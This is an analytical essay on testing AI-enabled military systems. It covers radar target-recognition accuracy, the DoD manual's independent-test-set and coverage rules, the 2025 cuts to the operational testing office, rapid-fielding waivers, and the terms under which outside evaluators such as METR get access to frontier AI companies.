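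The public performance figures for Project Maven, the Pentagon's main effort to find objects in imagery with AI, are poorly documented. In February 2024 Bloomberg reported that analysts in the army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while the figure for Maven was about 60%, and less than 30% in snow. Bloomberg published these numbers with the help of people who had used the system, so they carry some weight. But the report did not include the number of images, the type of sensor or the definition of a correct identification. It also gave no figure for human analysts in snow, so readers cannot tell how much of Maven's drop came from the software and how much from images that were harder for everyone.

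Both accounts are several years old, and the military has changed its software since. They are useful signs that large losses also occur outside university datasets, but they are too imprecise for 25% or 30% to serve as an estimate of how a current recogniser would perform.

### Better training data and newer networks

If Simpson was right about the cause, the obvious remedy is to train on the missing conditions. The scores of over 90% in familiar scenes suggest that this works for conditions in which developers can collect data. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Four depression angles, five scenes and 40 vehicle types already make 800, without counting turret positions or camouflage nets. For military vehicles the difficulty is often more basic, because the developer may have no access to an enemy's tank or to the aircraft that will carry the radar.

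Training on simulated radar images avoids the need for a real tank. In early work, Inkawhich and colleagues trained networks entirely on simulated images and reached about 91% accuracy on real ones in a public dataset called SAMPLE, but Camus and colleagues found that this test was unusually easy. The dataset's makers had built their simulations from computer models of the same vehicles that appeared in the real images, and had used notes and photographs from the measurements to match the vehicles' equipment. They had also shifted each real image to line up with its simulated counterpart, which is possible only if the vehicle has already been identified.

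When Camus and colleagues left out the alignment and added other T-72s and BMP-2s to the test, the best accuracy fell to 49%. They then made a more realistic training set from ready-made computer models from the internet, some with the turret at the wrong angle or a fuel barrel missing. Trained on this set, the best existing method recognised only 27% of the real MSTAR images, or 54% when the researchers also shifted the training images at random. The networks had learned the simulated images without difficulty, so the poor results could not have been predicted from their performance in training.

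They raised average accuracy to 75% by combining two ways of training on simulated images. Domain randomisation randomly changed the brightness and texture of the ground, the sharpness of the radar, the noise and the vehicle's position in each round. Adversarial training used an algorithm to alter each image slightly in the way most likely to cause a mistake. Accuracy still ranged from 96% for the howitzer to 48% for the scout car.

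That 75% may be better evidence of target recognition than the 99% scored by networks trained on real MSTAR images, because the simulated images did not reproduce MSTAR's fields and so the network could not learn which vehicle stood on which piece of ground. On the two types with several variants, it also did better than the network trained on a different real vehicle, scoring 77% against 72% for the T-72 and 80% against 68% for the BMP-2. The comparison was not like for like, because Camus and colleagues averaged the answers of ten large networks in one case and used an older, simpler network in the other. But it suggests that varied simulated data can be about as useful as real images of a different vehicle of the same type.

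Changing the network itself has helped less. In the same study, a larger network added about 7 points, while adversarial training added 16. Shaya instead tested SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, which might have been expected to make it rely more on the vehicle. It matched ConvNeXt on full MSTAR images, at 99.1%, but scored 79.2% on the background alone, compared with ConvNeXt's 73.3%. Its background-only score was also 4 points higher on ATRNet-STAR. Shaya suggests, but has not tested, that learning to fill in hidden parts of radar images may have made SARATR-X especially good at recognising terrain.

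SARATR-X also did worse than ConvNeXt in new scenes, scoring 16.8% against 22.8%. Shaya rightly reads little into that ranking, since the dataset's makers had tested the same two networks and found the opposite order, with 19.5% for SARATR-X and 16.5% for ConvNeXt. Shaya tried only one network of this kind, trained in one way, and a different method might reduce its use of the background. The best published score in the new scenes is 33.6% among networks that use only the strength of the radar echo.

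## Test rules for military systems that learn from data

When a system learns from data, testers have to control which data the developer has seen, as well as the weather and the crew. A radar recogniser that identifies 97% of vehicles in familiar scenes but 23% in new ones would score 97% in a test that used only familiar scenes. The testing office set out rules for this in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational and live-fire tests of autonomous systems and systems that contain AI. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known answers, such as radar images labelled with the type of vehicle.

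Even if a model scores well on a dataset, testers must evaluate it inside the whole system, with its operators and on the hardware it will use. For example, engineers may have to compress a model to fit a drone's small computer, and the compressed version can make different mistakes from the original. Testers must also check whether users notice when the system behaves unexpectedly.

### The four datasets

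The manual divides a program's data into four sets:

| Dataset | Use | Content | Does the developer see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers train the model on it | Real data, synthetic data or both | Yes |
| Validation | Developers check how well the model is learning and adjust its settings | Drawn from the same population as the training data | Yes |
| Test | Developers and testers assess the finished model | May come from the same population as the training data | Yes |
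| Independent test | Testers judge performance in realistic conditions | Examples like the training data and examples unlike it | No |

Testers withhold the independent test set because developers have strong reasons to do well on whatever data the evaluator uses. Brown, Curtis and Goodwin (2021) warn in the MIT Lincoln Laboratory report *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* that a buyer who judges models mainly by accuracy on known data may choose one that has memorised those data over one that can handle real variation. They had seen many cases in which the defense community did not separate training data from test data, although doing so is standard practice in machine learning.

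Hidden data become less useful each time testers reuse them. A developer who gets a score after every attempt can keep the changes that raise it, gradually fitting the model to pictures that nobody on the team has seen. The manual encourages testers to enlarge the independent set over time, which helps, but repeated attempts are an advantage even when the pictures are new. A recogniser with a true success rate of 90% has about a 10% chance of getting 22 pictures right out of 22, and about a 40% chance of doing so at least once in five such tests. Testers would need to limit the number of attempts or account for them in the pass rule, and the manual sets no rule for this.

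The independent test set must not share any examples with the other three. This rule alone is a weak safeguard because it still permits near-duplicates like those in the standard ATRNet-STAR test. The manual therefore also requires out-of-distribution examples, which come from conditions unlike those in the training data, to show whether the model can cope with diverse and changing conditions. The set must also allow for spurious or erroneous inputs.

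The manual does not specify the share of out-of-distribution examples, although the overall score depends heavily on it. Shaya's radar recogniser would average 82% if one-fifth of the test set were new scenes and 60% if half were. Brown and colleagues suggest measuring performance on subsets of the test data, even when nobody knows how common each condition will be.

### Are the test data adequate?

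The manual tells test agencies to define criteria for an adequate test. It gives two examples of what they could measure: how similar the test data are to the training data, and whether combinations of features found in the operational environment also appear in the dataset. It gives no formula or minimum value for either.

Where testers can measure the distance between training and test data, as they can with viewing angles, Brown and colleagues recommend checking how performance changes as the distance grows, since a robust model should get worse gradually. Testers also need to compare the test data with conditions in the field, because a large distance alone doesn't make a test useful. Pictures of kitchens, for example, would be very different from a vehicle recogniser's training data but useless for testing it.

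**Combination coverage** is one way to do this. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, adapted it from software testing. Testers list the features that matter, divide each into a few values, and choose how many features to consider together. For pairs of features, the formula is:

coverage = (pairs of values that appear in the dataset) / (pairs of values that are possible)

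Suppose the drone's developer trained the vehicle recogniser on thousands of pictures, but all of them were of these three types:

| Type | Background | Season | Configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | field | dry | bare |
| 2 | trees | dry | netted |
| 3 | field | snow | bare |

Three features can be paired in three ways, and each pairing has 2 × 2 = 4 combinations of values, so 12 pairs are possible. The training data contain eight of them:

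| Features | Pairs present | Pairs missing |
|---|---|---|
| Background and season | field–dry, trees–dry, field–snow | trees–snow |
| Background and configuration | field–bare, trees–netted | field–netted, trees–bare |
| Season and configuration | dry–bare, dry–netted, snow–bare | snow–netted |

Coverage is 8/12, or 67%. The data include no netted vehicles in snow, the combination that caused the long delays in the earlier drone example. A planner who checked one feature at a time would miss this gap, because both backgrounds, both seasons and both configurations appear in the data.

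The testers could build an independent set from four types of picture: field–dry–bare, trees–dry–netted, trees–snow–bare and field–snow–netted. These contain all 12 pairs, so coverage is 100%. To see how much of the test is new to the model, they can use what Cody and colleagues call set difference combinatorial coverage:

set difference = (pairs in the test data but not in the training data) / (pairs in the test data)

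Here it is 4/12, or 33%. The test set covers every pair but only four of the eight possible three-way combinations. It has no netted vehicle among trees in snow, for example.

Cody and colleagues tried the method on handwritten digits. They trained a neural network on 9,000 upright images, then tested it on images rotated by 15° to 90°. They described each image by four features: which digit it showed, whether the digit had a closed loop, how dense the image was, and which of 25 regions it fell into on a map made by a second network. Coverage helped to identify the harder images. At a rotation of 45°, the classifier got 49% of images right when every pair of their feature values had appeared in the training data, but only 18% when at least one pair was new.

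But coverage was a poor guide to the size of the problem. The classifier had scored 99% on upright digits, so even the "covered" images at 45° were much harder for it. As the rotation increased from 15° to 90°, accuracy fell from 95% to 17%, while the share of pairs in the rotated data that were new stayed between 5% and 10%. The share of upright pairs missing from the rotated data did rise, from 4% to 28%. When the researchers left out the feature based on the second network, they found no relation between coverage and error, because turning a digit hardly changes its loops or density. Similarly, a list of only background, season and configuration would give no warning about a new camera.

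### When to use coverage and when to use power

A dataset can reach 100% coverage with one picture of each type, which is essentially why Gilmore criticised the low statistical power of combinatorial designs in 2013. In the same memorandum, DOT&E explained that these designs do work when the outcome is deterministic, meaning that the same settings always produce the same result. One run then shows whether a combination works, and statistical power has no useful meaning. Gilmore associated such tests mainly with developmental testing and with operational tests of business software.

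A trained recogniser will often give the same answer every time it sees the same picture, but "a netted vehicle in snow" describes thousands of different pictures, and the recogniser may get some right and others wrong. The outcome for that combination is therefore random from the tester's point of view. Cody and colleagues also acknowledge that testing each combination once may not be enough for machine learning.

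Suppose the recogniser succeeds on 60% of pictures of netted vehicles in snow. One picture has only a 40% chance of revealing a failure, but six independent pictures have a 95% chance of revealing at least one, so a small test can show that a problem exists. However, the success rate estimated from six pictures has a standard error of 20 percentage points. To estimate the rate to within 10 points either way at 95% confidence, the testers need about 90 pictures.

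With a thousand pictures of each of the same four types, the testers would have plenty of statistical power, but they still could not separate the main effect of netting from an interaction between background and season, because the four types happen to form a resolution III design. To separate the two, the testers need pictures of all eight types.

Coverage is the right tool for finding gaps in a dataset before anyone relies on it, and for finding faults in conventional software, such as a crash that occurs only when one camera setting is combined with one map format. Testers need a design with enough statistical power to measure how well a recogniser performs and identify which conditions make it worse. They can use both methods on the same program, checking coverage first and then calculating how many examples each condition needs. The manual includes combinatorial testing among its methods.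 This is compatible with the 2013 memorandum as long as nobody presents high coverage as proof of good performance.

Wiesbrock objects instead that combinatorial selection ignores how often conditions occur. A pair of values seen every day and one seen once a year count equally towards coverage, so the results cannot predict average accuracy unless testers account for those frequencies. The manual calls for an independent set that represents the operational environment but also contains unfamiliar examples, which may be rare in that environment. Testers can include extra rare cases and reweight the results, as they would with any balanced design.

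### Access to training data and models

Testers cannot calculate how much of a test is new to a model unless they know what the developer trained it on. The Department of Defense therefore requires program managers to give test agencies access to the training data, descriptions of that data and the model's technical specifications. Test agencies also help shape the contract so that they can obtain the trained model, its settings and access to the developer's computing environment. They should get enough detail to evaluate the developer's performance results.

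The contract matters because a government often buys a model without full intellectual property rights to it. Combination coverage is useful in such cases because testers can calculate it from the datasets without seeing inside the model. With access to the model, testers can run further checks, such as whether retraining it on the same data changes its behavior. According to the manual, planners should allow for this randomness.

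The test agencies must withhold the independent test data from the developer. They and the program manager set up a "trusted agent" to help develop and maintain the test datasets. The program manager, who may be under pressure to field the system, therefore has a say in who looks after the withheld data. The manual does not specify who can be the agent or how independent the agent must be.

Test plans must also identify which data are real and which are synthetic. If the testers make their supposedly independent pictures with the developer's simulator, their pictures and the developer's may share the simulator's mistakes, such as snow that never settles on a net. Excluding identical pictures would not prevent this.

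### Drift and retesting

After a system is fielded, someone has to notice when conditions move away from those in the test. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, written for the Pentagon's AI office, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) list changes in input data, worn sensors, material fatigue and a model's own learning after deployment among the sources of drift. They think a declaration that a system is fit for use should depend on continued checks, made periodically or in response to particular events.

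The manual requires the test strategy to include a plan for monitoring changes in the design or environment that may call for more testing. The program manager must set criteria that trigger a new operational test after fielding. Planners must also list the measures that testers will need to re-evaluate as the system gains new sensors or data feeds, or as the threat changes. Test organisations must "enable timely detection of data drift", but the manual does not define drift, name a detection method or specify how soon counts as timely.

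For the drone, a simple monitor could count missions over snow. In the earlier example, the recogniser fell below its threshold when snow made up more than about 21% of missions, so the army could write that figure into the plan as the trigger for recalculating the average from existing test results. But if the drone moves to muddy ground, there are no earlier results to use, and the army needs a new test. After a software update, the army also needs to repeat old tests, because an update that improves recognition in snow may make it worse elsewhere.

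Monitoring the inputs works best for covariate shift, in which the pictures change. It can entirely miss concept shift, in which the pictures look the same but the correct report changes, as when the enemy captures some friendly trucks and starts using them. To detect this, people have to check a sample of the system's answers against the truth, which is difficult when the trucks are behind enemy lines.

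The manual also requires testers to support automatic alerts and ways to switch a system off or return it to an earlier version. Going back can undo a bad update, but it will not help much if the environment has changed, because the older model may be no better prepared for the new conditions. Test plans must record when and how often developers retrain a model, including whether they do so during the test. Otherwise the final score may combine results from several versions without accurately describing any one of them.

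### Exclusions and later guidance

The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, or to generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. The testing office promised to update the manual when test procedures for these and other advanced types of AI mature. Frontier language models are generative, and developers commonly train them with reinforcement learning, so the manual does not cover them.

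The Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, has entries up to July 2026 and still shows the December 2024 edition of the manual, with no changes. That edition makes the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer responsible for guidance on testing AI, but the department later renamed that officer's organisation in November, according to Soldier Systems' *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

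Meanwhile, the department has adopted the kinds of AI that the manual leaves out. In August 2026 it added Grok and ChatGPT to an internal portal that already offered Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). It had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and the ones auditors examined included agentic AI and target recognition (GAO, October 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). A chatbot for drafting letters may never need an operational test. A weapon that contains generative AI can still fall under the general rules for operational testing, but its testers have no equivalent manual for handling the AI.

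The Department of Defense issued two guidebooks for developmental testers in 2025. One of them, *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook*, adds **formal methods**, which use mathematics to prove that a system has a stated property. For example, engineers might prove that a recogniser's answer for a particular picture will not change if every pixel becomes up to 2% darker. Such a proof covers every change within the limit, which no set of trials can do. But engineers must first express the property mathematically, and nobody has a good mathematical description of what a tank under a net looks like.

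The guidebook also recommends involving testers from the start of development, because developers revise machine-learning models continually and testers can help make sure the requirements are testable. It leaves generative AI and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to later editions.

In September DoD completed its guidebook on autonomous systems. DTE&A, the Pentagon office for developmental testing, had said the guidebook was meant to help testers evaluate systems repeatedly as their abilities grow and human operators are removed. Removing the operator can make earlier results obsolete even if the model stays the same. For example, if a drone sends reports by itself, no soldier is there to catch a wrong label, so the army needs to test the drone again.

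## The testing office's record and its independence

Congress created the testing office in 1983, after years of complaints that the armed services were buying weapons without finding out how well they worked. GAO's *Adequacy of DOD Operational Test and Evaluation* (1983) summarises testimony from that June, in which auditors told Congress that testers were short of aerial targets and of equipment to imitate an enemy's electronic warfare, so DoD was fielding major weapons with little or no knowledge of what they could do. The auditors were also concerned that decision-makers were giving test results too little weight. The Senate backed the new office by 91 votes to 5, according to a letter from members of Congress published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

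### The Sergeant York gun

The army's Sergeant York air-defense gun shows what the office was for. It had twin 40-millimetre guns aimed by radar and was meant to protect troops near the front from helicopters and ground-attack aircraft. The army planned to buy 614 for about $4 billion and wanted them quickly. It let the competing contractors drop some requirements to lower costs, and combined developmental and operational testing in one short test.

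A later GAO review found that before production began, the army had little information about how reliable the gun was or how hard it would be to maintain. The other major weapons in the review, including the B-1B bomber, had also gone into production with too little operational testing. GAO also found that the summaries sent to Congress omitted or misrepresented some operational test results. The army's test agency had listed many of the gun's deficiencies but had not worked out what they would mean in the field or how much better the gun was than the one it would replace.

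Congress agreed to keep paying for the DIVAD gun only if Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, certified that it met its contract's performance specifications. The new testing office monitored the tests that followed, which included simulated combat. Its director, Jack Krings, told Time that the gun was "not operationally effective in adequately protecting friendly forces". Weinberger cancelled the gun in August 1985. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *DIVAD gun gets the axe* (1985), he said it offered only "marginal improvements" over existing weapons and that cancelling it would save $3 billion.

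Later accounts, including the lawmakers' letter, often list the gun's test failures among the reasons Congress created the office. But the tests that led to the program's cancellation took place about two years after the vote, so they are better evidence of what the office could do than of why Congress created it. The office could only report its findings. Weinberger made the decision, and another secretary could have bought the gun despite the same results.

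### Verdicts in fiscal 2025 and the nine years before

In its annual report for fiscal 2025, DOT&E compared the year's verdicts on effectiveness, suitability and survivability with those of fiscal 2016 to 2024:

| Verdict | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2016–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Operationally effective | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Operationally suitable | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

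The right-hand column shows that over nine years, only about half of the systems that received a verdict were fully effective or suitable, and fewer than a third were survivable. Most of them had presumably already been through much developmental testing, so success at that stage did not reliably predict success with real users in the field.

The changes in 2025 are much harder to interpret because they involve so few systems. If the earlier rates still applied, chance alone would produce four or fewer effective systems out of 11 about 21% of the time, three or fewer suitable systems out of 13 about 6% of the time, and six or more survivable systems out of 12 about 12% of the time. The fall in suitability is the hardest to attribute to chance, but when three comparisons are made, one will often look unusual.

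The systems were not a random sample either, because the office oversees programs that are very expensive, interest Congress or the department's leaders, or provide a critical capability. It published 28 evaluations in 2025. In ten, it lacked the data to judge at least one of the three properties, usually because the test came early in the program. In eight, it did not try to judge at least one property, because an earlier report had covered it or it was out of scope. If several immature programs came up for evaluation in the same year, that year's results would look bad even if weapons in general were no worse.

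In the table, partial successes also count as failures. Of the seven systems in 2025 that were not fully effective, the office judged four partially effective and three not effective. Some could not complete one of their main missions, some broke down too often, and some performed poorly in certain realistic conditions. An official could accurately report either that 8 of 11 systems had worked, counting partial successes, or that 7 of 11 had fallen short.

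All ten systems that fell short on suitability had problems with reliability, availability, safety or training. Survivability problems came mainly from cyberattacks. Testers tried cyberattacks more often than other threats that do not involve hitting the target, such as jamming or chemical contamination, so a verdict of "survivable" may be weak evidence that a system can withstand those other threats.

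### A rifle on a three-day mission

The army's new XM7 rifle, which carries an electronic sight called the XM157, shows how performance can depend on how long a mission lasts, a condition that is easy to overlook. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an article by POGO, which campaigns for government accountability, quotes the testing office's annual report. The report found that the rifle with its sight had "a low probability of completing one 72-hour wartime mission" without a critical failure.

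A short test could easily miss such a weakness. Suppose a rifle has an 80% chance of getting through each day without a critical failure. Its chance of getting through three days is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. A tester who fired it for an afternoon would probably see no critical failure. The finding covers the rifle and sight together, so on its own it doesn't show which one caused the problem.

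POGO wanted a further, mission-level test. Because the new ammunition is larger, each soldier would carry 140 rounds instead of 210, and only a trial with whole squads could show whether the better sight and heavier bullet make up for the smaller load. In August 2025, the office dropped the rifle from its list for operational testing and kept it only for live-fire testing. POGO opposed the cuts to the office and chose an example that supported its case, but the reliability finding came from the office itself.

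The Sergeant York is the other clear case of a weapon that entered production and then failed under more realistic conditions. The two weapons are very different, and we can't tell from either how often this happens. The nine-year totals are better evidence of that.

### Why some tests were inadequate

The reliability of a verdict depends on the quality of the testing behind it. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E judged the adequacy of testing in 26 evaluations. It found the testing adequate in 16, partially adequate in six and inadequate in four, which was similar to the proportions in the previous nine years.

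The office gave six reasons for the shortfalls:

- the service had fielded the system early, without operational testing;
- the version tested did not represent the version fielded;
- the testers did not carry out the test as planned;
- the simulations were inadequate;
- there were too few data for a rigorous analysis;
- limits on the test range or its instruments made the test unrealistic.

Most of these would apply equally to a test of the army's drone. For example, if the developer changed the recogniser after the test, the results would be for software that no platoon was using.

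The recurring gap in arctic and tropical coverage arose earlier, when the office reviewed test plans. It approved plans with this gap and added a caveat, but a caveat does not ensure that the missing tests take place. The office was stricter about simulation. It rejected only one test plan and one overall test strategy during the year, both because the programs had not set aside enough resources to check their simulations.

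Some of the shortages that auditors described in 1983 remain. The office reported that the navy needs a mobile target that accurately represents a diesel-electric submarine, and that recent programs for electronic warfare on ships had only two validated models of enemy threats. It also asked for mock-ups of enemy vehicles with the camouflage and decoys that real crews use. Without them, testers cannot include a vehicle under camouflage netting in a test, however well they choose which conditions to vary.

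### The charge that testing causes delay

Critics say operational testing delays weapons that troops need, and there is some support for this. GAO found that programs frequently cite problems discovered in testing as a reason they cannot deliver faster. The average time major programs expected to take to deliver a first capability also rose, from about 10 years in 2019 to about 12 in 2025.

But a test doesn't necessarily cause the delay that follows it. Suppose a trial reveals that the drone's radio fails in rain, and the manufacturer takes eight months to replace it. The program manager can truthfully blame a problem found in testing, but without the test the army would have received the same radio and a platoon would have discovered the fault in the field. To measure the delay caused by testing itself, analysts would have to separate the time spent waiting for a range and running the trials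 from the time spent on repairs. The rise from 10 years to 12 doesn't separate them, and GAO attributes it to a slow, step-by-step approach to development as a whole.

Starting tests earlier would probably help more than cutting them. A December 2025 GAO review, cited in the lawmakers' letter, found that the policies covering most of the department's weapons spending largely left out involving testers early. A radio fault is cheap to fix while the radio is still on a test bench. The testing office agrees, and wants to reduce or even eliminate the separation between contractor, developmental and operational tests. That would save time but make it harder to keep the developer's influence out of the operational results.

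Still, if the drone doubles the number of enemy vehicles that platoons find, every month of delay leaves some platoons worse off. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, had this in mind in November 2025 when he said, as Military Times reported, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." But the department uses operational tests to find out what the operational risk is. Without a test, a faster program may reduce that risk or increase it, and nobody will know which until the weapon is in use.

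### The cuts of May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cites an internal review that found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year. Most of that would have to come from outside the civilian payroll, since the largest published estimate of the job losses is 96 posts, which would mean saving more than $3 million per post. The memorandum also ended the office's contractor support within seven days.

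GAO published these figures for authorised civilian posts in June 2026:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

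Other accounts start from different totals. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 authorised civilian posts before the cut, 106 of them filled. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives 94 staff, including 82 civilians. The totals differ partly because one counts posts and the other people, and partly because one includes military staff. That does not explain why GAO's table adds up to 89 posts rather than 126. The table may leave out posts in directorates that the office abolished. All the accounts give 30 civilians after the cut, a reduction of about 63% to 76%, depending on the starting total. By January 2026 the office had recovered to about half the total in GAO's table. Cyber and space recovered most, while land warfare had 5 of its 19 posts left.

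The oversight list had between 237 and 266 programs from fiscal 2021 to 2024, then fell from 265 to 173. GAO's table shows that 173 was the number left after the removals, though Breaking Defense describes it as the number before them. POGO counted a fall from 251 to 152 because it left out programs listed only for live-fire tests.

The fall somewhat overstates the loss of oversight, because some programs had finished testing, the department had cancelled others, and the office had merged some entries. The office decided that other programs no longer needed oversight, and these matter most for judging the cuts. GAO's published table does not give the number in each group.

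The remaining staff have more to do, even with a shorter list of programs. There were about 3.0 programs per civilian post before the cut, 5.8 just after it and 3.8 in January 2026, calculated from GAO's table. These ratios are rough because the posts include administrative staff, but they agree with what GAO heard from action officers, who assess individual programs. The officers said they had been given more programs, programs in fields they did not know, such as electronic warfare, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months when the contractor's work stopped.

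GAO concluded that the cuts limit the depth and breadth of the office's oversight, although it found they had streamlined some processes. The action officers thought weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but they are also best placed to know. GAO did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with a problem the office had missed because of the cuts.

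The annual report cannot settle the matter yet. Test adequacy in fiscal 2025 was close to its usual level, but the fiscal year ended only four months after the memorandum, and many of the tests would have been planned well before it. The smaller office was also judging the adequacy of tests it had overseen itself. Its verdicts on effectiveness and suitability were harsher than usual, so there is no sign that it had become more lenient toward programs.

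GAO's findings about rapid programs may matter more than the staff numbers. The department's "middle tier" pathway lets the services develop and field weapons without many of the usual steps, and the law does not explicitly place these programs under the office. In February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of about 110 such programs, according to Military Times, even though Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. Action officers feared that the services could use the pathway to avoid operational tests.

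### How well the law protects the office

The law protects the Director more firmly than the staff. According to Counsel Stack's *10 U.S.C. § 139 (Director of Operational Test and Evaluation)*, the president must choose a civilian based on fitness for the job, without regard to political affiliation, and the Senate must confirm the choice. The president can dismiss the Director but must tell both houses of Congress why. These rules did not prevent a secretary of defense from removing most of the people who work for the Director.

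Hegseth's memorandum also put the office's senior civilian leaders on leave and appointed Carroll Quade, then the navy's deputy for test and evaluation, to perform the Director's duties. He was still performing them when he signed the annual report in March 2026. The arrangement let the office run for months without a Senate-confirmed Director, though Quade's earlier job does not show that he favoured the navy.

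More junior staff have also taken over the jobs of the office's senior deputies. GAO found that the senior deputies had dealt with the services on more equal terms, and that this affected how seriously the services took the office. Congress responded in the defense act for fiscal 2026 by requiring the secretary to request enough money for the Director to carry out the office's legal duties. Congress also asked the office to report on the effects of the reorganisation, but by May 2026 the office had missed the deadline.

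In August 2026 the lawmakers asked Hegseth to restore the annual reports that the office had taken off its website. They pointed out that if the annual report is classified or restricted, the law requires the Director to also give Congress an unrestricted version. Public access is a separate safeguard. POGO learned about the XM7's poor reliability from an annual report, and outsiders need to be able to read the reports to ask why the office stopped overseeing operational tests of the rifle.

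### Waivers and the 30-day deadline

The department's AI strategy goes further than the staff cuts. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to rapid fielding. It told the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by law. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as saying that such barriers "are now treated as operational risks".

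The board cannot waive the initial operational test that section 4171 requires for major programs. It can presumably waive rules that exist only in department policy. These would include most of the AI test manual, such as its requirement for an independent test set. The strategy does not single out the manual or any other test rule for removal. But a tester who insists on withholding data from a developer is now in a weaker position if the program manager can appeal to a board whose purpose is to remove barriers.

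The same under secretary, who is responsible for removing barriers to AI, now also supervises the department's AI office, which writes guidance on testing AI. GAO reported in October 2026 that the office had answered directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025, and that it had trouble finding enough staff for its work on responsible AI.

The strategy also requires the AI office to arrange with vendors for the latest models to be deployable within 30 days of public release, and the department is to treat this as a primary criterion when it buys models. The stated reason is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This may well be true for an assistant that drafts letters, since a clerk can correct a bad draft and an old model wastes time every day, but the case is weaker for a model that helps choose targets.

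Thirty days is enough time to ask a model many thousands of written questions, but it is much less suitable for a trial with soldiers, who have to learn the system before testers can measure how well they use it. A month also doesn't usually include both dry ground and snow. Testers could save time by preparing the scenarios, users and pass criteria before the model comes out, but the strategy does not provide for this.

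In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security. It also called for a proposal for an AI test range if Congress provides the money. The memorandum directed agencies to bring in the most advanced models quickly, but it set no 30-day limit of its own.

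Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, agree that many of the old barriers should have been removed, but object that the department has not built up the staff and facilities to evaluate what it adopts. They also argue that rushing can defeat its own purpose, because operators will stop using a model if they keep running into failures that nobody warned them about. They report that the department missed its July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations under its strategy, but they do not show that either testing or a lack of it caused the delay.

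### Outside evaluators at AI companies

Outside organisations that test frontier models depend on the companies for access, and until recently some needed a company's permission to publish. In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI supplied the final model, a version it called "railfree" and access to the model's raw reasoning. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, but readers could not tell whether the review had changed anything.

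Anthropic has since offered METR much better terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. The company wants to narrow the gap between what evaluators and its own staff know about its systems. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) that the team's six members get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the team as they would to colleagues.

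Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. It can require METR to remove information in a few categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, without revealing what was removed. This safeguard is useful because a company that abused its right to redact would risk having the evaluator say so.

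Anthropic is also working with other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It announced the Accenture partnership in September, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Embedded evaluators are to have access comparable to an employee's, and they can report incidents. But Anthropic acknowledged that no standard yet existed for what they should see or how they should report their findings.

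| Evaluator | Basis for access | Who can hold back findings |
|---|---|---|
| Testing office | Federal law | The department can restrict the annual report, but Congress must also get an unrestricted version |
| METR at OpenAI, June 2026 | Non-disclosure agreement | OpenAI had to approve the post |
| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Commitment by the company | Anthropic can require redactions in set categories, and METR can comment on them |
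| Accenture at Anthropic, September 2026 | Partnership with the company | No standard yet for how embedded evaluators should report |

The testing office has powers that none of these evaluators has. It can refuse to approve a test plan, and the department cannot make the final decision on full production of a major program until Congress has received the office's report. An AI company that invites evaluators in can normally release a model regardless of what they find.

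Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued a month before the October announcement that METR could not do the job because it had too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and because Anthropic could take back any authority it gave METR. METR acknowledges the social ties and says it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. The right to publish without a veto answers part of this criticism, but six people are still very few to check a large company, and the access still depends on Anthropic's commitment.

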